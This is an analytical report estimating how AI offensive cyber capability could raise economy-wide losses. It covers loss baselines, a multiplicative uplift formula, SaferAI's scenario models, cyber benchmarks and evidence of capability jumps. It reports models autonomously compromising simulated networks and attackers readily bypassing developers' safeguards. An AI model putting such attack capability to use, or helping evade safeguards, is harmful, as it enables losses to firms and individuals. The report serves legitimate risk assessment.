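# How AI-enabled offensive cyber capability changes economy-wide cyber risk

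## What economy-wide cyber risk is and how large the losses are now

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system, disrupt it or steal from it. Attacks cause many small losses and a few very large ones. A pensioner might lose savings to a fake bank website, or a factory might stand idle for a week because criminals have locked its files. Economy-wide cyber risk is the probability distribution of all such losses in a year, across every organisation and person in an economy. AI models have recently become good at much of the technical work behind attacks. Estimates of how far that will raise losses, and whether one new model could raise them suddenly, must start from how large losses are today and how well they can be measured.

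### Flaws, exploits and fixes

Many intrusions start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. To use it, the attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that gains access or causes damage through the flaw. The software's maker fixes the flaw by publishing a patch, a corrected version of the faulty part, which every organisation running the software must then install. Some install it the same day, while others take months or never do.

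A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some organisations have not yet patched. Public flaws usually get a numbered entry, called a CVE, in the shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that a bank and its software supplier, for example, can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The number of CVEs shows how many flaws people have found and registered, and it can rise steeply while the number that attackers use stays flat.

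Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, so even victims with good backups have a reason to pay.

AI models can now do large parts of this work alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test conditions helped the model, because its safeguards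 were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start. Models can also find many flaws quickly. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies using its Mythos model found zero-days five to ten times faster than before. These abilities soon spread beyond a few developers. AISI found that by mid-2026 the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

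### Risk as a distribution

Nobody knows what next year's cyber losses will be, but we can assign probabilities to possible outcomes, such as a fairly ordinary year, a bad one, or a year in which something disables half the country's payment systems. The expected annual loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Tail risk is the part of the risk that comes from rare, very large events. The two can change separately, as the following invented example shows.

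In a hypothetical economy of 10,000 firms, each firm has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an attack. The expected loss is $10,000 a year per firm and $100 million for the economy. If the attacks are independent, about 100 firms are hit each year, and the total loss is nearly always between $80 million and $120 million. If instead all the firms run the same program, and the 1% is the chance of an attack on it that hits every firm, the economy loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, and each firm's own risk is the same as before.

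Cyber risk to an economy is more than the risk to a typical firm multiplied by the number of firms, because an incident can spread between firms through shared software, suppliers or financial links. The risk of such spread is called systemic cyber risk, and a firm that assesses only itself will miss it.

The losses a firm records also differ from the losses to the economy. Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier, paid a ransom of $4.4 million in 2021, and the casino operator Caesars paid $15 million in 2023, but Surnow points out that the ransom is often the smaller part of the cost. The credit bureau Equifax spent $221.5 million in the short term after its data breach, then $575 million to $700 million on legal settlements and at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements. Some of a firm's losses are gains for someone else, so they are not losses to the economy as a whole. For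 example, a settlement is income to whoever receives it, and a rival may pick up the sales that a firm loses after an attack. Equifax's accounts also omit the harm to customers whose data was stolen, except where courts made the company pay for it.

### What would count as a sharp shift

A sharp shift is a large rise in economy-wide cyber risk that can be traced to one AI model and happens faster than defenders can adjust.

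Any cut-off for a "large" increase in losses is a convention, but an extra $100 billion a year worldwide is reasonable because AI developers have used sums of about that size to define catastrophic harm. The increase may be in average losses or in the tail, meaning rare but very large losses. If the chance of the common attack in the invented economy rose from 1% to 2% a year, expected losses would double, but there would still be no loss in 98 years out of 100 on average.

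A rise in losses is a sharp shift if it happens faster than defenders can adapt. Losses that doubled over one summer would qualify, because most organisations would not yet have changed anything. The same increase spread over ten years may still be a serious problem, but firms would have time to replace old systems and insurers to reprice their policies.

Attributing a rise in losses to one AI model requires comparing actual losses with what they would have been without that model but with every other model and older hacking tool still available. The difference is the model's marginal risk. Ten successive models that each add a little could together cause a very large rise without any sharp jump. A model could also come out just before a year in which losses would have been high anyway.

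### The baseline: about $500 billion a year

Judging what a 20% rise in losses would mean requires an estimate of current losses. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, is the most careful recent attempt at one. It collects 27 estimates of various parts of the global total. Only seven are figures published by the original source. The GovAI team roughly inferred the other 20 from surveys, police complaints, cryptocurrency flows and similar data.

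The baseline covers three of four kinds of cost. Direct costs are money that passes from victim to criminal through theft, fraud or ransom. Response costs are what a victim spends afterwards on investigators, replacement equipment, lawyers and fines. Defence costs are spending on prevention. The baseline leaves out the fourth kind, indirect costs, because estimating them takes too much guesswork. These are nearly everything else, such as interrupted business, damaged reputation, the value of stolen intellectual property, public services that people cannot reach, and lost trust in doing things online. Leaving them out is defensible, but it makes the baseline weakest for tail risk, because interruption is a large part of the harm when an attack stops many organisations at once, as WannaCry did in 2017.

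The total includes losses from both attacks on computers and fraud that uses them, such as romance scams. Lukosiute and colleagues give two reasons for including fraud. Police forces already see AI in fraud operations, and criminals who steal personal data mostly sell it for use in fraud, so the harm of a corporate breach often ends up as a consumer's loss.

The estimate for businesses starts from the UK government's 2025 survey of 2,180 firms. In the past year, 43% of firms had noticed a breach or attack, and about 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. These firms estimated that their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three figures and converting to dollars gives roughly $726 per UK business, including those that were unaffected.

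The survey asked only about the cost of the worst incident, but its answers on frequency imply around 20 attacks a year for the average affected firm. To estimate the cost of all attacks, GovAI's team multiplied the worst-incident cost by three, reasoning that losses are very uneven and the worst incident probably accounts for a large share of the total. They call this a subjective judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. A multiplier of one would reduce the world total for businesses to about $60 billion, while a multiplier of 20, which treats every attack as being as bad as the worst, would raise it to about $1.2 trillion. The team also multiplied by 1.8 to include the public sector and by 32 to scale British losses to the world in proportion to GDP.

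The estimate for individuals comes from a survey of about 10,000 American adults that Breen, Herley and Redmiles ran in the summer of 2020. The survey covered six types of crime and implies an average loss of about $49 per adult per year, of which $38 is bank and card fraud. Those six types make up only about 30% of the incidents against individuals in FBI complaint data, so the GovAI team divided the loss by 0.30 to account for the rest, then scaled it up by population and GDP.

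Estimates of defence spending come from three market-research firms, whose figures for 2024 range from $155 billion to $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues used $200 billion, roughly the middle. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after incidents, which the business figure already includes. They had no data on how large that share is, so they assumed it was half.

| Component | Calculation | Result | Figure in the total |
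|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and public bodies, direct and response costs | $726 × 3 × 1.43 million firms × 1.8 × 32 | about $180 billion | $200 billion |
| Individuals, direct losses | $49 × 1.25 (inflation) ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 | about $207 billion | $200 billion |
| Defence spending | half of about $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Total | | | $500 billion |

The 90% interval around the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This range reflects the researchers' uncertainty about the current size of the losses, not the distribution of yearly losses that defines economy-wide risk. A survey of one or two ordinary years provides very little information about rare disasters, so the $500 billion is closer to the cost of a normal year than to an expected annual loss, which would have to include a share of the catastrophes that have not happened yet.

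Lukosiute and colleagues list the six crimes' share of the total as 14% in 2024, down from 30% in 2019, as investment and cryptocurrency fraud grew, but their formula for individual losses divides by 30%. They defend 30% as the right share if one counts incidents, and concede that counting dollars may be more correct. Dividing by 14% would put individual losses at about $440 billion and the overall total near $740 billion. That total is still inside their interval, but it suggests that their central figure is too low.

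### Where the trillions come from

Other estimates are much larger. The security company eSentire put the cost of cybercrime in 2024 at $9.5 trillion, and *Cybercrime Is The World’s Third-Largest Economy. AI Attacks And Defends* (Fox, 2026) repeats in its headline a comparison common in the trade press. If the GovAI estimate is roughly right, such figures are ten or twenty times too high.

Companies that sell protection against cybercrime gain publicity from alarming totals, which is a reason to doubt eSentire's number but doesn't prove it wrong. A more serious problem is that eSentire published no method, so nobody can check which crimes the number covers or how the company got from individual cases to a world total.

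Data from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime, allow a rough check on the vendors' $9.5 trillion estimate. The centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, which scales by GDP to $63 billion worldwide. For the vendors' estimate to be right, only about one dollar in 150 could be reported. Estimates of the share of victims who report are far higher. A former head of the centre put it at 10% to 12%, and the UK's National Crime Agency says about 14% for fraud. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI counts mainly direct losses and vendors' totals include more, but indirect costs would have to be enormous to explain the difference. With a 10% reporting rate, the FBI data imply global losses of about $630 billion. If victims with large losses nearly always report them, the figure could be as low as $70 billion.

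Figures in the trillions also come from respectable modelling that people have quoted for the wrong purpose. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what attackers could destroy if they succeeded everywhere, without accounting for the probability of an attack. The second treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third calculates the share of revenue each victim lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applies those shares to whole industries. But incidents get into such a database because they were severe, so the method assumes every firm would lose as much as the worst-hit firms in its industry. Lukosiute and colleagues note that $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of world GDP, and they read RAND's totals as upper limits on what is exposed, which seems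 right.

### Small percentages of a large number

The extra damage is the baseline multiplied by the percentage rise. If the baseline is $500 billion a year, a 20% rise adds $100 billion a year, a 2% rise adds $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion.

These sums matter because AI developers and lawmakers use similar ones in their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards, refers to harm in the "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Anthropic's first safety policy mentioned the same level, but later versions dropped the number. Elon Musk's company xAI uses $1 billion, as does SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Somewhat more efficient phishing and somewhat quicker break-ins could plausibly together raise losses by 20%, without any new kind of attack. A 0.2% rise is so small that almost any useful tool might produce it.

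The uncertainty in the baseline carries straight through, however:

| Extra damage per year | Rise needed if the baseline is $100 billion | If $500 billion | If $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

The 20% figure is also less solid than it looks because it depends on definitions. "Hundreds of billions" literally means at least $200 billion, which would require a 40% rise. The baseline includes $100 billion of defence spending, which is a cost of cyber risk but not really a loss from attacks. Without that spending, the baseline is $400 billion, and adding $100 billion would require a 25% rise. A model that could only break into company networks would mainly affect business losses, which make up half of the $400 billion. Those losses would have to rise by 50% to add $100 billion, unless the stolen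 data also increased consumer fraud. The thresholds are still not remote, but the 20% figure refers to a rise across all cybercrime, including fraud, after subtracting any losses that AI helps defenders prevent.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly focus on single disasters, but cybercrime does its damage through a very large number of separate incidents. WannaCry, among the costliest attacks on record, cost at most about $10 billion, or a fiftieth of the GovAI total for one year. A model could add ten times that much harm every year without causing any single event large enough to count under such a framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may cover more. It requires developers to assess the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and Lukosiute and colleagues think that wording could include large numbers of smaller attacks.

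### Why a rise of that size could go unseen

GovAI researchers think an extra $100 billion a year in losses would not be obvious. The simplest reason is that their interval for annual losses runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which includes both $500 billion and $600 billion.

The errors in cybercrime data change over time, which can obscure whether losses are rising or falling. A survey that missed half of all losses every year could still reveal a trend, because it would miss the same share each time.

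Recorded losses depend partly on how many victims report them. If the share of victims who complain to the FBI rose from 10% to 12%, recorded losses would rise by a fifth with no change in crime. The former head of the FBI's complaint centre put the share between those two figures, so the uncertainty in that one guess is as large as the effect one would be looking for.

The mix of crimes also changes. The six offences in the American survey fell from 30% of the total to 14% in five years, so a survey that still covered only those six would now miss most of the growth. In surveys of firms, a few answers can swing the average. The British survey had cost data from fewer than 80 large firms, ranging from 250 employees to more than 100,000. Including or missing one very large firm with unusually high losses could change the national figure by more than any AI model does. The UK government warns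 against extrapolating from these cost data.

The GovAI total includes defence spending, so it can rise even when losses do not. If firms responded to a new AI model by spending 20% more on security, and this kept losses unchanged, the total would rise by $20 billion.

Even a perfect count of losses would not show why they changed. Losses could grow because of a new AI model, or because more business moved online, a war drew in state hackers, or higher cryptocurrency prices made theft more profitable. Annual surveys also come out long after the events they cover, so a shift that takes three months could be over before the first figures appear. A higher chance of a rare disaster would not appear in loss figures until the disaster happened.

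Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching instead for traces of AI-written code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. They propose that a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists use such signs to judge whether losses in a given category of crime have risen by, for example, 20%.

Signs like these change sooner than loss totals. In early November 2026, British officials were reporting a surge in newly found vulnerabilities but had seen no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing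 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency did not estimate the resulting losses, and a count of attacks can't be converted into losses without knowing how many succeed and how much each success costs.

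## How better attack tools turn into expected losses

AI can raise cyber losses by drawing in more attackers, by letting each one attack more often, by making more attempts succeed, or by making each success cost the victim more. For a single type of attack, such as ransomware against small firms, the expected annual loss is the product of four numbers:

> expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

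Adding up the results for every type of attack gives the expected annual loss for the whole economy. Uplift is how much attackers' use of AI increases any of the four numbers.

### How small changes multiply

In a hypothetical economy, 200 criminal groups each attack 50 firms a year. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 10,000 attempts, 200 successes and an expected loss of $100 million a year. A new AI tool then brings in 25% more groups, lets each group make 20% more attempts, and raises the success rate to 3%. Now 250 groups make 15,000 attempts, 450 of them succeed, and the expected loss is $225 million. None of the three increases is larger than 50%, but losses more than double because the increases multiply (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.25).

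*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it, which in the example is 15,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1.5. Efficacy uplift is the same ratio for the probability of success, which is also 1.5 here. Target uplift means attackers can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims.

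Target uplift can't be expressed as a simple ratio because it changes several of the four numbers at once. Suppose the 250 groups use their new tool to attack bigger firms, where each successful attack causes a $1 million loss but stronger defences push the success rate back down to 2%. Only 300 attempts succeed, but the total loss rises to $300 million. Someone tracking only the success rate would miss this increase and conclude that AI had made no difference.

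The number of attempts and the success rate also have to use the same definition of an attempt. Murray and colleagues cite a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which they estimate would mean about 500 a day for every criminal involved. That count probably includes automated scans and mass emails. In their own model of ransomware against smaller firms, an attempt begins only when a gang launches an exploit against a particular firm. Either definition can give the right loss, but combining a count based on one with a success rate based on the other could make the estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

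### Bottlenecks

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of probabilities, because a break-in takes several steps and usually fails if any of them fails. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and each works half the time once the earlier ones have worked. The whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). An AI tool that made one step certain to work would raise this only to 6.25%. A tool that raised every step's success rate to 80% would raise it to 33%, more than ten times the original rate.

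Improving one step of an attack can multiply the attack's success rate by at most one over that step's current probability of success. Perfecting a step that already works 90% of the time multiplies the success rate by only 1.11, while perfecting one that works 1% of the time multiplies it by 100. If four steps each work 90% of the time and a fifth works 1% of the time, the attack succeeds 0.66% of the time. Perfecting all four easy steps would raise that to just 1%, while improving only the hard step to 50% would raise it to 33%. A model that improves every step except the hard one will therefore have little effect on losses.

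*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly argues that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that have been slow, expensive or too difficult for less skilled attackers. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take specialists months. Cost here includes time, labour, expert knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack against many victims. The paper calls a stage a bottleneck if attackers face serious hurdles there, which also makes it a good place for defenders to stop them.

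Rodriguez and colleagues proposed tracking these costs much as statisticians track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks that changes as attackers' habits do. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical attack sequences, and wrote 50 test challenges covering different stages. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50, but only four of the 28 medium challenges and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI was making attackers faster and more productive but was not yet causing disruptive change. The score is long out of date, but the cost argument still explains why attackers would make more attempts, which the loss formula does not.

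Suppose that an attack on a small shop has a 2% chance of earning the criminal $10,000, so it earns $200 on average. If the attack takes $500 of skilled labour, it isn't worth doing. If AI cuts that cost to $50, every similar shop becomes a worthwhile target, even though the success rate and the damage per attack stay the same. Cheaper attacks can thus spread to victims who were previously too small to be worth attacking. Skilled labour is the bottleneck in this example, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests that companies identify the bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful help.

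Expected losses also depend on which attackers improve, and helping weak attackers raises losses substantially mainly if they also attack more often. Suppose 20 skilled groups each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time, while 180 weak groups each make 10 attempts and succeed 1% of the time. The skilled groups account for 400 of the 418 successes. If AI triples the weak groups' success rate, the average group's rate nearly doubles, from 1.9% to 3.7%, but total successes rise by only 9%. If AI also lets the weak groups make 200 attempts each, total successes rise to 1,480, about three and a half times the original total.

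### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues built a model of this kind for each of nine types of attack, from an amateur altering an invoice to a state agency stealing weapons designs. They estimated losses without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with "saturated" AI, their term for AI that could solve nearly every task in two public tests of hacking ability.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected loss with October 2025 AI |
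|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then redirecting an invoice payment | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Stealing data using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Stealing passwords to sell to other gangs | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
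| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a smaller firm | Higher |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| Leading state hacking unit | Cutting power at a regional utility | Higher |
| Leading state hacking unit | Cutting power at a multi-state utility | Higher |
| Top-priority state operation | Stealing designs from a weapons maker | Lower |

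Each scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The two test scores are at the top, and the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of completing the harder steps and the damage each depend on one of them. Raising the scores therefore changes many factors at once, which is how the network represents an AI that gets better at several steps together. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 groups, such as gaining access or moving between machines.

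To model ransomware against smaller firms, Murray and colleagues started with a rough figure of 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, that 80 of those gangs attacked firms of the right size, and that 32 of the 80 both encrypted and stole files. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, so they narrowed the 32 to roughly ten gangs. They settled on 200 attempts per gang per year, given estimates of 150 based on available staff time, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on how often a gang would need a payout to stay together.

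Multiplying the estimated chances of success at each step gives an attack a 6.4% chance of succeeding overall. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery, plus ransom that averages $165,000 across all victims, about 30% of whom pay. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, and each success costs about $800,000 in total, the expected loss is $102 million a year. The inputs are very uncertain, and the plausible number of gangs alone ranges from one to 40.

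That $102 million is about 0.02% of GovAI's $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime. Even a tenfold rise in this scenario's losses would add less than $1 billion a year. Murray and colleagues say they often had to narrow their scenarios to make them tractable, so adding the nine results together would not give a total for the economy.

To estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts looked at test problems of increasing difficulty and estimated what each factor would be if criminals had an AI that could solve them. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty on each test, each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make for one scenario.

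This was too slow to repeat eight times, so the other scenarios rely on simulated experts. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in five roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of possible losses.

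### What the estimates show

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with October 2025 AI, and rose again at the saturated level. In the amateur phishing scenario, the simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information on victims. The attack on a large power utility is closer to the bottleneck example, because the simulated experts thought October 2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but AI at the saturated level probably could.

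None of the four factors in the loss formula accounts for most of the uplift across the scenarios, and a factor that matters a great deal in one scenario may hardly change in another. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. One reason the simulated experts gave was that more attempts increase the risk of drawing police attention. Murray and colleagues compared the factors on a logarithmic scale so that the contributions of multiplied factors could be added. On that scale, the higher success rate accounts for half of the invented economy's rise in losses from $100 million to $225 million, the extra groups for 28%, and the extra attempts for 22%.

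The simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware against smaller firms show how modest gains combine:

| Step | Without AI | October 2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files and disabling recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
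| Whole attack, with the other steps unchanged | 6.4% | about 10% | about 13% |

The last row multiplies the most likely values, whereas the study's results use the full ranges, which are wide. With October 2025 AI, the estimated chance of getting in ranges from 18% to 93%. Still, the table shows how the success rate can double without any step improving by more than about a quarter. Improving these five steps could raise the success rate at most about ninefold, to 59%, because the other steps would still sometimes fail even if these five always succeeded. Any larger rise in losses would require more gangs, more attempts or more damage.

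The human experts doubted whether AI would increase those numbers much. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is being accepted as one. The ransomware group LockBit, for instance, asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others replied that newcomers could reuse old, freely available ransomware, although victims may not take a threat from an unknown gang seriously. The experts also noted that ransom payments depend heavily on company policy and on what the victim can afford. Better hacking skills would not remove these possible bottlenecks.

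The evidence for target uplift was mixed. The number of gangs attacking smaller firms rose, but the number attacking large firms hardly did. More state hackers moved towards large utilities than small ones, especially at the saturated level, but successful attacks rose less against the large utilities.

The two falls in expected loss probably come partly from the study's method. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the most likely value stays the same. Under the study's formula for quantities, a range of 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10 has an average of 13.5, while a range of 8 to 12 with the same most likely value has an average of 10, which is 26% lower.

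### Why human and simulated experts disagree

In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the rise in total losses were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing each step differed by less than 6% on average. They differed much more on quantities such as the number of gangs, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the formula multiplies the quantities. If one person's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% lower than another's, their estimate of the loss is about 1/37 of the other's.

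The human estimates are not necessarily closer to the truth. They came from only nine volunteers, and a few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the distribution. One expert's estimate for a factor was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. No data link test scores to the number of crimes, so nobody can check either group's estimates directly. But if the simulated experts are generally too cautious about quantities, the results for the other eight scenarios are too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. That advice should also apply to the rough size of the uplift, because the two groups disagreed tenfold in the only scenario where they were compared.

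### What the model leaves out

Murray and colleagues held defences fixed because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, partly supports this view. It says that AI strengthens both attack and defence, but that the costs may favour attackers. It also says that the medium-term effect depends on computing power, economic incentives and who can use the best tools.

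Because the chances of success at each step multiply, defenders can make an attack much less likely to succeed by making one step harder. In the earlier example, raising all five steps to 80% gave attackers a 33% chance of success. If defenders then cut the chance at one step to 20%, the overall chance falls to 8%. It is reasonable to assume fixed defences for the first weeks after a new model appears, before most firms have changed anything, but over several years that assumption would probably exaggerate the losses.

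The model also assumes that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that attackers have easily got around developers' safeguards. Criminals can also modify open-weight models. Where safeguards do work, the estimates are too high. They suggest adding a factor to the formula to represent the probability that an attacker gets full access.

Another weakness is that people find it hard to account for rare, very large losses when asked for an average and a plausible range. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these extremes separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does this for worms. Its forecasters' median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold when they assumed that the relevant AI capability would become widely available.

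### Test scores as a measure of ability

The model's two tests are Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench tests whether an AI can find, exploit or fix real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Neither test measures everything relevant to the scenarios. For ransomware against smaller firms, Murray and colleagues linked the Cybench score to the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that the test's cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files. They concede that neither test is ideal for judging negotiation, and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either score. The tests also don't measure social engineering (tricking people) well, though it is central to phishing.

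Converting a score into a level of ability involves further guesswork. The best AI agent in the published BountyBench results found five of the 47 flaws on SaferAI's list, which ranks them from easiest to hardest. The five ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, and those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the model treats the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. The agent had found only two of those 14, and the other three it found were much harder. An AI with such uneven abilities might fail at a simple step in an attack and still get attackers past a difficult one that had been holding them back.

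The estimate also depends on which task is used to measure capability. In the original *BountyBench* (2025) results, the best agents found 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and fixed 90%. Murray and colleagues used the score for finding flaws because it was the hardest task and, in their view, the most relevant. But the ransomware gangs they model mainly use N-days, which are flaws someone else has already found, so the exploitation score seems more relevant for them, and it was already more than five times as high.

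Tests that require a complete attack avoid some of these problems because they measure success across the whole sequence of steps. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a shift toward such tests, because fixed tests no longer capture how leading models behave in realistic settings. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos has completed all of AISI's simulated attacks. This is better evidence that several steps are improving together than success on separate puzzles, but it doesn't show how many criminals will attack or how much each victim will lose.

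### Newer scores

The study's "state of the art", a Cybench score of 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview (*Section 3*) reports scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, on 35 of the 40 puzzles. AI had therefore reached the study's saturated level on Cybench by April 2026.

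Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page publishes results for ten agents, but they cover only 28% of the possible combinations of agent and task. The missing scores matter because, in the scenario of ransomware against smaller firms, BountyBench determines the number of gangs, their attempts and three of the five steps in the table above. Cybench determines only the other two steps and the damage. Updating Cybench alone raises the success rate from about 10% to about 11%, using the simulated experts' most likely values. Most of the remaining rise to 13% depends on how well current models find real flaws. Their score on this is almost certainly far above 12.5% by now, given how much faster companies using Mythos have been finding zero-days.

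*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, still describes SaferAI's model as relying mainly on these two tests. It also presents the model as part of the foundation for work in this field, so the model's inputs matter beyond the original study. New scores alone won't be enough to update the model, because once an AI solves every problem in a test, further improvement cannot raise its score, and the model has no level above "saturated". A replacement would need harder tests, and experts would then have to estimate the effect on crime again.

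The estimates would soon need another revision. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would double about three times between October 2025 and December 2026.

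## Whether frontier models have improved in jumps or along a trend

A doubling time describes the average trend across many models, and any single model can score well above or below that trend. Researchers measure the difference by fitting a line to the scores of earlier leading models and comparing a new model's score with the line's value at its release date. A capability jump is a score so far above the line that ordinary scatter doesn't explain it. Researchers usually give the gap in months. A model is seven months ahead of trend if the line reaches its score seven months after the model's release.

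A new model can be much better than the last one and still be on trend. If ability doubles every five months and a developer releases nothing for ten months, its next model should be four times as able as its last. Whether an improvement counts as a jump also depends on which tests and which companies' models are used to estimate the trend, and much of the disagreement about the models of 2026 comes from those choices.

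### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw, for example by reading a program and noticing where an outsider could overwrite part of the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack, for example by finding the input that makes the computer run the attacker's commands instead of just crashing. An attacker needs both skills to use a new zero-day, but only exploit development to use an N-day.

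When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed "a leap" in both discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The most thorough public check of that claim is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch found strong evidence of a leap in exploitation but much weaker evidence of one in discovery.

### Seven months ahead on exploitation

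Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. Developers report results on different tests, so a plain average would be like comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch's indices instead use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a simple version, the expected score depends only on the gap between the two:

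> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit weaker scores 27%, and a model one unit stronger scores 73%. Models three and five units above the test's difficulty score 95% and 99%. A two-unit difference in ability therefore changes the score by 46 points in the middle of the scale but only 4 points near the top, where the test is called saturated.

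On some tests, the highest achievable score is well below 100%. In each ExploitGym task, for instance, a model tries to run its own code on a target by exploiting one of 898 real flaws, but the test's makers think only 60% to 70% of those flaws make this possible. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score.

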